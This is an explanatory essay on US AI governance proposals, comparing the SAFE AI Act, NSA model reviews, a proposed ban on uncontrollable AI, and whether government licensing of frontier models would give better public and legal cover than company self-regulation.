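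The SAFE AI Act changes the most steps. Government evaluators would test models before both internal and public use, and models would have to meet government standards. A federal agency could also limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to take effect, while OpenAI went from its first "High" cyber model to its first "Critical" one in about seven months.

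The NSA would have 30 days to review each model and could take 30 more. OpenAI released three models in September 2026 alone, so one company could easily have three waiting at once. If the NSA missed its deadline, the company could go ahead. Josh Gottheimer, the congressman behind the bill, says private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, but the government would also need enough staff to finish reviews on time.

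Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and ban AI that is "too powerful for humans to control". Under a ban, adding safeguards would no longer make a dangerous model releasable. But an official would still have to decide which models are too powerful, probably using the same imperfect tests, and developers could still release any model below that threshold.

These bills may not pass soon. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats in the midterm elections. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and 67 Senate votes and 290 House votes to override a presidential veto. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes, but that one able to survive a veto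 might be too diluted to do much good. Meanwhile, the White House has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Would a licence give better cover?

A government licence would probably reassure people more than a company's own policy does, because they might reasonably expect a federal agency to be stricter. Employees would also find it harder to object to a release, since managers could answer that the government had approved it.

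The secret federal reviews may already offer some reassurance of this kind. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra for review and that the process was "productive". But neither the government nor the company has to publish the result, and the June executive order rules out treating these reviews as mandatory licences.

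A licence would give legal cover only if the law provided for it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers who choose to take part. Certified developers would then be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. People harmed by that misuse would lose their claim against the developer because of a judgement made before the harm occurred. Amodei's November proposals would instead leave companies liable even if they had followed all the new safety rules.

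But an agency loses no sales when it refuses a licence. Reassurance does no harm if the model is safe, so licensing is worthwhile if the agency makes enough fewer mistakes to justify the extra trust. In the earlier invented example, a developer tested 1,000 models and wrongly cleared 40 dangerous ones. If an agency wrongly cleared only ten, licensing would do more harm overall only if people's trust in the licence made each of those ten more than four times as damaging as each of the developer's 40. That might happen if hospitals and power companies dropped their own precautions for licensed models, but otherwise it seems unlikely.

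Government licensing is harder to justify if officials check paperwork rather than safety. METR (2025) published a sample framework drawn mainly from the EU's Code of Practice and partly from SB 53, and warned that it did not believe the document "reduces risks to acceptable levels". If an agency licensed companies for adopting documents like this, it would add the government's authority to their releases without making the models any safer.

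The public could judge a licence better if the agency published its criteria. The United States has long published the technical limits that bring a product under its export controls, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. De Mooy proposes the same for AI, with public thresholds for when a review is necessary and secret tests for the review itself. Companies would then know when they needed approval, but someone who lived near the railway station would still not know how much risk the agency was prepared to accept.
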